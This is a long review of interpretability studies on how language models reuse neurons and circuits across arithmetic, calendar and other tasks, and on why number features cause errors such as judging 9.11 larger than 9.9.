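These scores describe where a neuron writes, not whether the model needs it. The researchers tested that by ablation, setting either the 28 neurons or all the other neurons in the layer to zero. The calendar figures below are for offsets of up to one full cycle:

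| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons zeroed | All others in layer 18 zeroed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The 28 neurons make up about 0.2% of the layer. Zeroing them lowered accuracy by 42 to 71 percentage points, while zeroing the other 99.8% lowered it by only 2 to 13. This is strong evidence that all four tasks depend on the same small group. But calendar accuracy stayed well above chance, so the model must have some other way to reach many of the answers. The ablations cover only these four tasks, so they do not show how much the neurons matter to text that involves no addition.

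The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Two neurons deal with whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed just these two, the model gave less probability to the correct month and more to its neighbours. A fault in this pair might therefore cause errors of one month, one hour or one unit. Such a fault could affect any sum, whereas the lookup feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku handles only one pair of last digits.

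How the neurons combine two angles is less certain. Adding angles requires multiplication, as a standard identity shows:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that GPT-J uses identities like this, but could not isolate the step. Llama's neurons are better suited to this step because each one multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. Feucht and colleagues think this arrangement helps the model multiply the two, though they have not shown that the model follows the identity.

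For "four hours after 18:00", the groups with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 all point to the correct angles for 22, while those with periods 50 and 100 are nearly inactive. Since 2 and 22 have the same angle on all four active circles, the model must use other information to distinguish 02:00 from 22:00. That information may come from neurons below the cut-off. Feucht and colleagues also suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods, because with only the 28 neurons active in the layer, the model made most of its addition errors on large numbers.

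Goodfire attributes the sharing to models having a limited number of parameters, so that training favours using the same ones for related tasks. The study does not test this explanation, and it covers only Llama-3.1-8B and questions that count forwards. Questions that count backwards, such as "What month is four months before July?", might involve other neurons.

### Symbols, words and code

Naganna and colleagues looked for neurons shared across different ways of writing a problem, rather than across subjects. In each of the three models they tested, which have about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, they found that bare expressions, word problems and Python code depend on many of the same neurons. For addition in the largest model, Llama-3-8B, they identified 784 shared neurons in the second half of the network. Neither team checked whether these include the 28 in layer 18, and the two teams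 used slightly different versions of the model.

The overlap between formats was greatest when Naganna and colleagues kept the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer, and it fell as they added less important ones. This pattern suggests that the formats share a core of neurons, along with others that matter more to one format than to the rest. If the formats merely shared a large pool of general-purpose neurons, the overlap should have kept growing.

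They also tested whether the shared neurons are enough on their own by replacing the activity of every other neuron in the later layers with its average. With a shared set drawn from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer, the model favoured the correct answers to additions and subtractions almost as strongly as before. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. They left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the experiment does not show that the formats share the steps that read the problem and bring the numbers together.

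A shared neuron may not do exactly the same job in each format. Naganna and colleagues labelled the neurons using the kinds of rule that Nikankin and colleagues had described, such as responding to a range of results or to a remainder. For addition, 54% of the neurons had identical labels in all three formats, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For subtraction it was 24%, for multiplication 20% and for division 25%. Partial matches were much more common. Naganna and colleagues conclude that arithmetic is largely independent of format, but their evidence that the formats share neurons is stronger than their evidence that those neurons do the same job in each.

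### Where the errors arise

The calendar questions that Llama-3.1-8B gets wrong follow a clear pattern. "Three months after June" has a sum of 9 and stays within the year. "Four months after October" has a sum of 14, so the answer wraps round into the next year. Feucht and colleagues tested offsets of up to two full cycles, which produce sums of up to three cycles:

| Task | Sum within one cycle | Sum in the second cycle | Sum in the third cycle |
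|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% |
| Hours | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% |

For offsets of up to one cycle, accuracy was 82% for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours. All the month and hour errors, and three of the four weekday errors, came from questions where the answer wraps round. If the model simply rotated around a circle, going from December to January should be no harder than going from June to July. The addition itself isn't difficult for the model either, since it got 97.2% of plain sums right with numbers up to 100.

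Two sets of swaps help to locate the errors. The first recovered the correct sum (30 for "twenty months after October", for instance) in 63% of swaps from wrongly answered months questions. The other 37% may not all be addition errors, because the same procedure recovered the expected sum in only slightly more than 60% of months questions overall. Copying activity out of a failed run shows what the model got right before it failed, whereas Naganna and colleagues copied activity into failed runs.

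In the second set of experiments, the researchers copied activity in the opposite direction, from a plain sum into a months question. The model's answers became less accurate as the sum grew, and its mistakes closely matched those it makes on ordinary months questions. Since the sum came from an addition prompt, the calendar question's own addition could not have caused these mistakes. Many of the errors must arise later, when the model converts the sum into a month.

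These results suggest that wrong months and wrong sums seldom occur together, even though zeroing the 28 neurons damages both tasks. Llama-3.1-8B got 34.7% of all months questions wrong, but only 2.8% of the plain sums. If each months question were paired with its own sum and these error rates held, at most about 8% of the wrong months would be accompanied by a wrong sum. Feucht and colleagues did not measure this overlap directly.

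Rewording a question can reduce accuracy more than zeroing the shared neurons does. Accuracy was 81% with the standard wording, 51% when the question asked for the month of a birthday, and 19% when it asked when a pregnant woman will give birth. The last result is a drop of 62 points, compared with 44 points from zeroing the 28 neurons under the standard wording. Without swaps on these prompts, it isn't clear whether the model misreads the question, adds wrongly or fails to convert the sum.

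Engels and colleagues used another wording with the closely related Llama 3 8B, which got 143 of 144 month questions right but only 29 of 49 weekday questions. Feucht and colleagues found weekdays easier than months. The comparison is rough because the model versions and scoring methods differed. Still, a fault in a shared adder should make both tasks worse rather than change which one is easier.

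Months, weekdays and hours could also share the conversion step. The model is less accurate on all three when the answer wraps round, and if one mechanism subtracts the length of the cycle for each of them, a fault in it could cause errors in all three without affecting plain sums. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model makes the conversion, but they found that it answers calendar questions better than equivalent problems that ask for the remainder directly, such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?" This makes it less likely that the model uses a single general-purpose remainder calculation, but the three calendars might still share components that explicit remainder problems do not use.

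## How much different tasks share

The neurons that Llama-3.1-8B reuses for sums, months, weekdays and hours all help with addition. Those four tasks therefore can't show whether models reuse components generally or only when tasks need the same computation. To find out, researchers have to compare tasks that have little in common, but in the early studies they mostly chose tasks that seemed likely to overlap.

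### Early evidence of reuse

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model. In the names task, a sentence mentions Matthew and Robert and stops just before saying whom Robert gave a ring to, and the model should continue with "Matthew". In the colours task, the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. Both tasks require the model to pick one item from the prompt, and in both, some attention heads detect a repeated word, such as "Robert" or the object in question. Later "mover" heads then copy a name or colour into the prediction. Of the 32 heads that matter most to either task, 25 (78%) matter to both.

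The two tasks differ mainly in the heads that guide the mover heads. In the names task, three inhibition heads direct the mover heads away from the repeated name. These inhibition heads are also active in the colours task, but they don't single out the wrong colours, and the model answered only 49.6% of the questions correctly. Merullo and colleagues forced four heads to attend to the wrong colours: these three and one that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, which suggests that inhibition affects them in the same way in both tasks. This isn't a practical repair, because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong.

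Less similar tasks shared fewer components. Merullo and colleagues also found circuits for naming a country's capital and for choosing a plausible end year for an event. Only 17–25% of the components in these circuits also belonged to the circuits for names or colours. The circuits for names and colours also overlapped less in larger models. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although some heads in GPT-2 XL still did the same job in both tasks.

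In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe attention heads that perform one operation on many kinds of sequence. These successor heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "January" into "February", "first" into "second" and "A" into "B". They exist in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia-1.4B, they act on features for the last digit of an item's position, so "2", "32", "second" and "February" share a feature. A simple readout trained only on numerals gave the correct last digit for 94 of 102 other items, including months and letters. Last digits repeat every 10 positions, and Feucht and colleagues later found the same period in calendar questions.

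Lan and Barez (2023), in *Interpreting Shared Circuits for Ordered Sequence Prediction in a Large Language Model*, studied how GPT-2 Small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. Three important heads appeared in all three circuits. They then kept one circuit at a time, disabled everything else and measured how strongly the model still favoured the next item over the last one. With only the numerals circuit, the model kept 48% of its normal preference on number words and 114% on months. A figure above 100% means that some of the disabled parts had been reducing this preference. The months circuit transferred less well, keeping only 44% on numerals and 32% on number words. With only the circuit for the names task, the model favoured the wrong item on all three.

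In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small transformer on ten ways of editing a string of symbols, found a circuit for each, and tested whether the circuits could be combined. One operation, echo, writes the string and then its last symbol again. Neither the circuit for repeating a whole string nor the one for reversing it could perform echo alone, but together they did so with 78% accuracy. Other combinations reduced accuracy. The reversal circuit reversed 96% of strings correctly, but only 45% when combined with the circuit for swapping the first and last symbols. Overlap between circuits did not reliably predict what they could do, since the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more than most pairs but performed relatively badly on each other's tasks. The model was trained only on these edits, so larger models trained on ordinary text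 may organise their circuits differently.

### Six tasks and two measures

Two similar tasks may share a component because they need the same computation or because every task needs that component. Li and Subramani designed their study to distinguish these possibilities. Their six tasks are two-digit addition, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the names task, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in the prompt, and two sets of multiple-choice science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. They tested two versions of Gemma 2 2B, two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen3-4B.

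Patching every neuron separately would take too long, so they estimated importance in two ways. Both methods compare the original prompt with one altered so that the answer changes, and both use the same basic product:

estimated importance = change in activity × sensitivity of the answer to that activity

The first method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), averages the sensitivity over five steps between the two prompts. The second, RelP (relevance patching), calculates it once, with a simplified version of the model's nonlinear operations. For each example, Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of heads and MLP blocks, or the top 10% of MLP neurons. A task's circuit consists of the components kept for at least half of its examples.

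They measured overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = number of components in both circuits / number of components in at least one

The overlap between two circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. In GPT-2 Medium, 25 attention heads matter to both the names and colours tasks, four matter only to names and three only to colours, so the overlap is 25 / 32, or 0.78.

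Overlap alone doesn't show whether a circuit matters more to its own task than to others, so they also calculated a specificity gap:

specificity gap = accuracy drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating each of the other five circuits

Suppose that ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on sums by 60 percentage points, and ablating another task's circuit lowers it by 58 points on average. The gap is only 2 points, so the other tasks' circuits matter almost as much for sums as the addition circuit does.

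### Blocks overlap, neurons mostly don't

The results depend heavily on the size of the unit. The last column of the table gives the typical share of an example's most important units that belong to the task's circuit.

| Unit | Method | Gap when zeroed | Gap when set to average activity | Share that recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 1.6 points | 88.6% |
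| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 points | 6.9 points | 78.4% |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 36.1 points | 3.9% |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 30.7 points | 4.5% |

For circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating another task's circuit does about as much damage as ablating the task's own. The overall difference is 5.4 points, and almost all of it comes from the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points. In the other three models, it is between −1.0 and 1.1 points. For circuits made of neurons, ablating the task's own circuit does far more damage than ablating another task's. These neuron circuits also overlap little, with a Jaccard index of at most 0.19 for every pair of tasks except ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, which come from the same benchmark and reach 0.35 to 0.56.

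Part of the overlap between blocks follows from how few there are. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuits contain about two dozen components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Suppose that two tasks each select 22 of the 26 blocks. Each leaves out four, so they must have at least 18 in common, and

Jaccard index ≥ 18 / 26 ≈ 0.69

This would be true of any two tasks. Li and Subramani found values between 0.62 and 1.00 in the Gemma models, with identical circuits for logic and names. The Llama and Qwen models have many more heads, and their circuits overlap less. Yet their gaps under EAP-IG are also small, from −0.6 to 2.7 points, so the shortage of blocks can't be the whole explanation.

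Addition is a partial exception, because it seems to depend on some heads or blocks that matter much less for other tasks. In a stricter test, Li and Subramani kept only the heads and blocks that recurred in every example of a task, then compared the circuits in pairs. For every task except addition, ablating the parts that two circuits shared did the most damage. Ablating the parts found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition but an average of 25% on the other tasks.

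Learned features are another fine-grained unit for building circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as small and as accurate as circuits made of learned features. About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reproduced almost all of the model's ability to match verbs to singular or plural subjects. Li and Subramani repeated their own experiments in Gemma 2 2B using learned features. The specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, compared with about zero for heads and blocks. Feature circuits were about ten times smaller than neuron circuits.

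On the addition task, about 41% of the important features in a typical sum recurred in at least half of the sums, compared with 4% of the important neurons. A model may therefore use the same features for different sums but spread them over different neurons. On the names task, ablating the recurring features or neurons left accuracy unchanged, even though ablating the top features for a particular sentence made the correct name much less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary from sentence to sentence.

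### A shared block without a shared algorithm

If two tasks use different neurons in the same MLP block, ablating the block removes both groups of neurons, which would produce small gaps for blocks and large gaps for neurons. For the same reason, editing a whole block's weights risks changing more than the intended behaviour.

Some components may also do work that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits: 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head gives 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text and only 10% to the body of the prompt, which researchers often interpret as a head doing nothing. Another gives 74% to the body of the prompt, attending strongly to the digits in sums, the true and false values in logical expressions, and the names in the names task. The third divides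 its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

The head that attends to digits and names may be finding the words that matter in each task. But this explains little about how the model adds numbers or chooses a name. The evidence is also preliminary, since it consists of attention patterns on 16 prompts per task, and Li and Subramani did not investigate what the 14 MLP blocks do.

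The same head may do different things in different tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examines heads that represent which task a prompt calls for. On average, two styles of prompt for the same task shared 73% of these heads, and the shared heads produced the same outputs. A head used in different tasks often produced different outputs for each. To show that two tasks share an algorithm, researchers therefore need evidence of what the shared component does, such as the swaps between sums and months by Feucht and colleagues.

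### How much depends on the method

The two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, often produce different circuits for the same task and model. Their circuits have an average Jaccard index of only 0.23 for heads and blocks, and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks average 0.56 for heads and blocks, so changing the method can alter a circuit more than changing the task does.

Much of the disagreement is over the kind of component. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG selects almost only MLP blocks, while RelP selects many more attention heads. The results also depend on the cut-off. When Li and Subramani raised it from the top 10% of neurons to the top 30%, the specificity gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points for EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 for RelP. A claim that two tasks "share 78% of their heads" is therefore incomplete without the method and the cut-off.

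In *K-MSHC* (2025), the measured overlap also depended on the cut-off. Gemma-9B's circuits for grammar and arithmetic overlapped by about 20% when they included weaker attention heads, but the strongest heads hardly overlapped. Different circuits can also have similar effects. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), searches based on different relations between words returned different sets of heads, but these sets repeatedly contained a common core that also worked for other kinds of relation.

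The contrast between blocks and neurons is more reliable than any particular overlap figure. It appears with both attribution methods, and it holds whether the researchers set activity to zero or to its average. But Li and Subramani only tested models with at most 4 billion parameters, and their tasks did not include long-form writing or multi-step reasoning.

### Does reuse follow the computation?

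In Llama-3.1-8B, the same 28 addition neurons serve four tasks, all of which need a sum. The neuron circuits for the tasks in Li and Subramani's set overlap little, but only one of those tasks, addition, clearly needs a sum. The two findings would be consistent if models reused neurons for the same computation, whatever the subject.

The low recurrence of neurons within a task isn't a serious objection to this. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is about 24,000 neurons per example, and most of them probably contribute very little. The circuit for addition has 851 neurons, about 4% as many. A group of 28 neurons could be selected for every sum and still make up only about 0.1% of each example's selection. Many of the other neurons may follow narrow rules that apply only to certain sums, like those Nikankin and colleagues found.

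Li and Subramani's multiple-choice tasks offer a better test than their Jaccard indices suggest. For both the colour and science questions, the altered prompts changed the order of the answers, so the circuits should mainly contain components that help the model choose the right letter. If reuse follows the computation, the tasks should share neurons even though one is about colours and the other about science. But in Gemma 2 2B, the colour circuit has 6,874 neurons and the ARC Challenge circuit only 173. Even if the larger circuit contained the smaller one entirely, the Jaccard index would be

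173 / 6,874 ≈ 0.025

The index therefore can't distinguish nearly complete reuse from almost none here. But Li and Subramani's average overlaps for each task imply that about half or more of the neurons in the two ARC circuits also belong to the colour circuit, compared with about 3% if the neurons were selected at random. Addition shares an average of 25 neurons with each of the other tasks, compared with about 9 expected by chance. The excess over chance is far greater between the tasks that require choosing a letter. These tasks also have similar layouts, so some of the shared neurons may respond to the layout.

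Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested many more tasks in much larger models. They used 46 tasks in four domains and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task they selected the top 0.1% of MLP neurons. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Mathematics and computer code, both in the formal reasoning domain, shared substantially more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning did.

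They then ablated the neurons for one task and measured accuracy on another:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Less than 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, so this pattern could reflect subject matter rather than computation. Han and colleagues found that similarity in meaning between prompts did not fully explain the overlap. They also examined GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of the words but performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from reasoning, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. These results favour computation as the explanation, although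 GPT-2 also differs from the newer models in size and training.

The domains may have much in common even though the effects across them are small. Han and colleagues also looked for neurons whose activity changes between an original prompt and an altered one. A neuron used to process English may be equally active on both, so its estimated importance would be zero even if every task depended on it. For example, the language tasks include choosing between "is" and "are". Ablating the neurons used for this choice need not affect the model's answer to a sum, even if ablating the neurons used to process the question might.

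Some neurons seem to have a general role. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) compared the most influential 0.5% of neurons for seven tasks, including legal and mathematical reasoning. In two Gemma models, at least 5% of the selected neurons were influential across tasks, but in GPT-OSS-20B, the neurons for one task hardly overlapped with those for the others. The overlap in the Gemma models means that shared computation can't explain all reuse, unless it includes general steps such as reading the prompt.

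Even tasks that need the same computation may not share components. In GPT-2 XL, the names and colours tasks had none of their ten most important heads in common, even though both require choosing an item from the prompt. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to reach the same result. Model size can't be the only factor, because Han and colleagues found substantial sharing within domains in models many times larger.

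The evidence suggests that tasks are more likely to share neurons when they need the same specific computation, though the amount of sharing varies between models. A more direct test would keep the subject the same and change the computation, for instance by ablating the 28 addition neurons and testing the model on questions about months that require no addition, such as "What month is Christmas in?" If sharing depends on the computation rather than the subject, accuracy should hardly change.

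## When number features fire in the wrong context

A model can also go wrong by using a working component in the wrong context. In July 2024, the question of whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger spread on social media. According to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the models that answered 9.11. As a decimal, 9.9 is bigger, because it equals 9.90. But version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, just as verse 9:11 comes after 9:9 and 11 September comes after 9 September.

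### Bible verses in a decimal question

In *Monitor* (2024), Meng, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, examined neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it made the same mistake with 9.8 and 9.11. Their tool finds neurons that are highly active on a prompt or have a large estimated influence on the answer. It groups them by what they usually respond to, and the user can switch a group off. The groups for this question included neurons for Bible verses, the September 11 attacks and gravity. Switching off neurons of this kind raised accuracy on decimal comparisons by 21 percentage points.

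A verse or date written as 9.8 comes before one written as 9.11, so neurons for verses or dates could plausibly push the model towards the wrong answer that 9.8 is smaller. Objects falling near the Earth's surface accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, but that is no reason to treat 9.8 as smaller than 9.11, so the gravity neurons may be active only because the number is familiar.

The gain in accuracy from switching off the neurons is better evidence than their activity, but a choice between two answers is easy to disturb. If a model leans towards the wrong answer, almost any push away from it will raise accuracy. The gain also doesn't show whether the altered model can still put verses and dates in order. If the neurons work properly and are only firing in the wrong context, switching them off should make the model worse at those tasks.

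A reader's comment on *Introducing Transluce*, a letter from the lab's founders, gives anecdotal evidence of a similar case. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no r's. The lab's tool showed active neurons for currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed those neurons, the model counted two r's.

### Tokens, wording and layout

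*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, attributes the error to tokenisation instead. Tokenisers often split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". On this account, the model compares the last tokens and treats 9.11 as larger because 11 is larger than 9.

The split may make the mistake more likely, but it can't be the whole cause, because models can get the same tokens right or wrong depending on the surrounding text. TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) describes how ChatGPT and Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, corrected themselves once users added "in terms of numerical value". That evidence is weak, because a follow-up is also a hint that the first answer was wrong, and only one other answer was possible.

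In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) avoided this problem by changing only the prompt's layout. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared 9.8 and 9.11 correctly in one layout and wrongly in others. Copying the output of the layer 10 attention heads from a successful run into a failing one corrected the answer, and copying in the opposite direction caused the mistake. This can be consistent with Transluce's account, because attention heads help determine which neurons become active in later layers.

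The study has serious weaknesses, however. Its 1,000 trials repeat one question with random sampling turned off, so they amount to little more than a single observation. It reports in one place that a question-and-answer layout fails and in another that the same layout succeeds. It also reports error rates such as 95% and 25% from ten runs per model, but ten runs can only give multiples of 10%.

Its most useful result may come from a small test of five pairs of decimals. A model that always read the numbers as software versions would get all five wrong. Llama failed on 9.8 vs 9.11 and 10.9 vs 10.11, but not on 8.7 vs 8.12, 7.85 vs 7.9 or 3.4 vs 3.25. Neither tokenisation nor Bible verses can easily explain this difference, because 8.12 splits into tokens in the same way as 9.11, and verse 8:12 comes after 8:7 just as 9:11 comes after 9:8. The fame of 9/11 might explain the first failure but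 not the second. The repair at layer 10 worked only for 9.8 vs 9.11.

### The reverse mistake

In 2026, Opper, a company that sells AI tools, put the original question to four newer models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3), and all of them answered correctly. But the question is now famous, so models may have learned the answer and still have the underlying weakness.

Some evidence from 2025 suggests this. In UNU's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem*, GPT-5 was given 10.9 = x + 10.11 in one mode of Microsoft 365 and answered x = −0.21. The correct answer is 0.79, exactly 1 higher. A user in the forum thread *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve* found that a chat version of GPT-5 solved a similar equation about 45% of the time when the prompt was on one line, but only about 10% of the time when the same text was on three.

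Models can also make the opposite mistake and read version numbers as decimals. Zhu (2025), in *9.9 vs 9.11*, asked several models "which version is bigger: 9.9 or 9.11". Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11 but explained its answer as if the numbers were decimals. Zhu suggests that developers fixed the decimal question by making models favour the mathematical reading. Two prompts are too few to establish this, but the results are consistent with it.

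*SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026), a much larger test of version numbers, found errors that may have a similar cause. It tested six models on 240 questions about whether a software version satisfies a given rule. For Cargo, the package manager of the Rust programming language, "> 1" means version 2.0.0 or later, so version 1.0.5 does not qualify. Models often accepted it, apparently reading the rule as "later than 1.0.0". All six scored about 60% on Cargo questions of this type, where always giving the more common answer would have scored 56%. They made few or no mistakes on basic version questions.

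Including the relevant rule in the prompt corrected most errors, but telling models to break the problem into intervals did not help. Chen and Liu think the models mostly know the rules but fail to apply them, though they acknowledge that the prompt may have supplied a rule the models lacked. They did not look inside the models, so the link to ordinary number comparison is a guess.

### Quantities and strings of digits

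Whole numbers create a similar conflict. The text "911" can be a quantity or a string of digits, as in a telephone number. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which the two readings lead to different answers. The model must choose which of two test tubes, at 685 or 791 parts per million, is closer to a required concentration of 785. The 791 tube is closer in quantity, 6 away rather than 100, but 685 differs from 785 by only one digit. The table gives the share of wrong choices, averaged over both orders of presentation.

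| Model | Three-digit numbers | Five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

Llama has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so its three-digit errors can't come from splitting numbers into several tokens. The smaller Llama model must have learned from its training text that 785 and 685 look alike.

Context influences whether a model treats a number as a quantity or as a string of digits, but doesn't fully determine it. Marjieh and colleagues also asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. On average, digit similarity alone accounted for 21% of the variation in the ratings. This fell to 16% when the prompt marked the numbers as integers, using the programming notation int(), and rose to 31% when it marked them as strings.

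Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that a model's errors also reflect the digits of a number more than its size. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and Llama 3 8B is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In long sums, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit. When it compared two numbers that differed in one digit, it was wrong 6% of the time if that was the last digit and 8% if it was the first of three. A model that compared sizes directly should make far fewer errors when the numbers differ by several hundred than when they differ by a few units.

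Using simple readouts of the model's internal activity, Levy and Geva also recovered all of a number's digits with 91% accuracy, but a readout for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. To test whether the model uses the digits, they altered the activity for one digit in a way that should change that digit by 5, turning 375 into 325, for example. The model produced the exact intended number in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half, so it probably has other sources of information about the number.

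Representing a number as separate digits helps a model do exact arithmetic but can mislead it about which of two concentrations is closer to a given value, even when the representation isn't faulty.

### Numbers that leak into an answer

Models also seem to reuse some of their representations of size for different kinds of quantity. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) describes directions in a model's activity that track properties such as a person's birth year. Changing the activity along one of these directions changed the model's answer, but it also had large side effects on other numeric properties. Some directions may therefore represent a general range of numbers.

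Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, measured this overlap by training readouts on one property and testing them on another. In Llama 3.1 8B, a readout trained on the year someone started working predicted birth years better than a readout trained on birth years. People born later generally start work later, but the work-year readout still tracked birth year after statistically controlling for the year work began. Overlap between other properties was often weaker, and the researchers found no single set of directions that represents every kind of number.

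They also tested whether numbers in a prompt affect the answer. For example, they gave the areas of several other places before asking for the area of Sapporo. The models' answers shifted towards the average of the examples, and the shift was larger with more examples and in smaller models. But such examples are somewhat relevant, since they indicate the usual scale and units of the answer.

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied anchoring, the psychologists' term for the influence of an irrelevant number on an answer. They took 100 factual questions, each with nine possible answers, and began each prompt with a sentence about a slot machine that showed a low or high number. In the control prompts, a string of X's replaced the number.

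All four models' estimates shifted towards the anchor. The effect was largest in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where low anchors lowered the average estimate by 14% of the range of options and high anchors raised it by 20%. If the options run from 15 to 49 days, a 20% shift is about 7 days. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shifts were only about 4%. The anchor was always one of the nine options, so part of the effect may come from models being more likely to choose a number that has already appeared, whatever its size.

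Low and high anchors acted through much the same pathways. About two thirds of the connections between components that ranked in the top 5% by importance for one also ranked in the top 5% for the other. Connections found with low anchors accounted for the effect of high anchors almost as well as those found with high anchors, and vice versa. Selecting connections captured the effect much better than selecting whole components did, which suggests that the effect depends more on where information goes than on any one biased component.

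Earlier studies did not always find anchoring. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports no effect in GPT-3 over 840 queries about the length of a sequence. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found no significant effect in several GPT models when the hint was irrelevant. The effect also depends on the format. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both anchors shifted answers in the expected direction on 66% of questions with nine options, compared with 2% with two options.

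### Misplaced or defective

A misplaced feature and a defective one can both produce a wrong number, but they predict different errors on other questions. Suppose that one model reads decimals as if they were versions, and that another has a defective digit feature that makes it read 8 as 3:

| Question | Correct answer | Decimals read as versions | 8 read as 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger decimal: 9.8 or 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 | 9.8 |
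| Larger decimal: 9.8 or 9.5 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| Later version: 9.8 or 9.5 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 8 + 1 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

The first model makes mistakes only where the two readings disagree. For two decimals with the same whole number before the point, the readings always agree if both have the same number of digits after it. If one has a single non-zero digit after the point and the other has two digits from 10 to 99, the readings disagree in 360 of the 810 possible pairs, or 44%. The second model makes mistakes on any subject where 8 affects the answer, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku would with a faulty lookup feature.

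The two faults even push correlations in opposite directions. A defect in a shared part tends to make tasks fail together. A model that leans too far towards the version reading fails on decimals but not on versions, while one that leans too far towards decimals does the reverse. Suppose that 10% of checkpoints read everything as versions, another 10% read everything as decimals, and the rest choose correctly. On questions where the readings disagree, each task fails in 10% of checkpoints, but the two never fail together:

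(0 − 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.90) ≈ −0.11

So two tasks can compete for the same components and still show a slightly negative correlation between their failures.

The repairs differ too. If a sound feature fires in the wrong context, a clearer prompt may be enough, such as "as decimals, which is larger?" Improving the step that recognises the context would be a more lasting repair, but that step could also contain a defective component, and errors could spread more widely if many tasks depend on it. Switching off the misplaced feature may correct the decimals but harm the tasks that need it. A defective feature has to be repaired or replaced, and rewording the question will help only if it leads the model to use other components.

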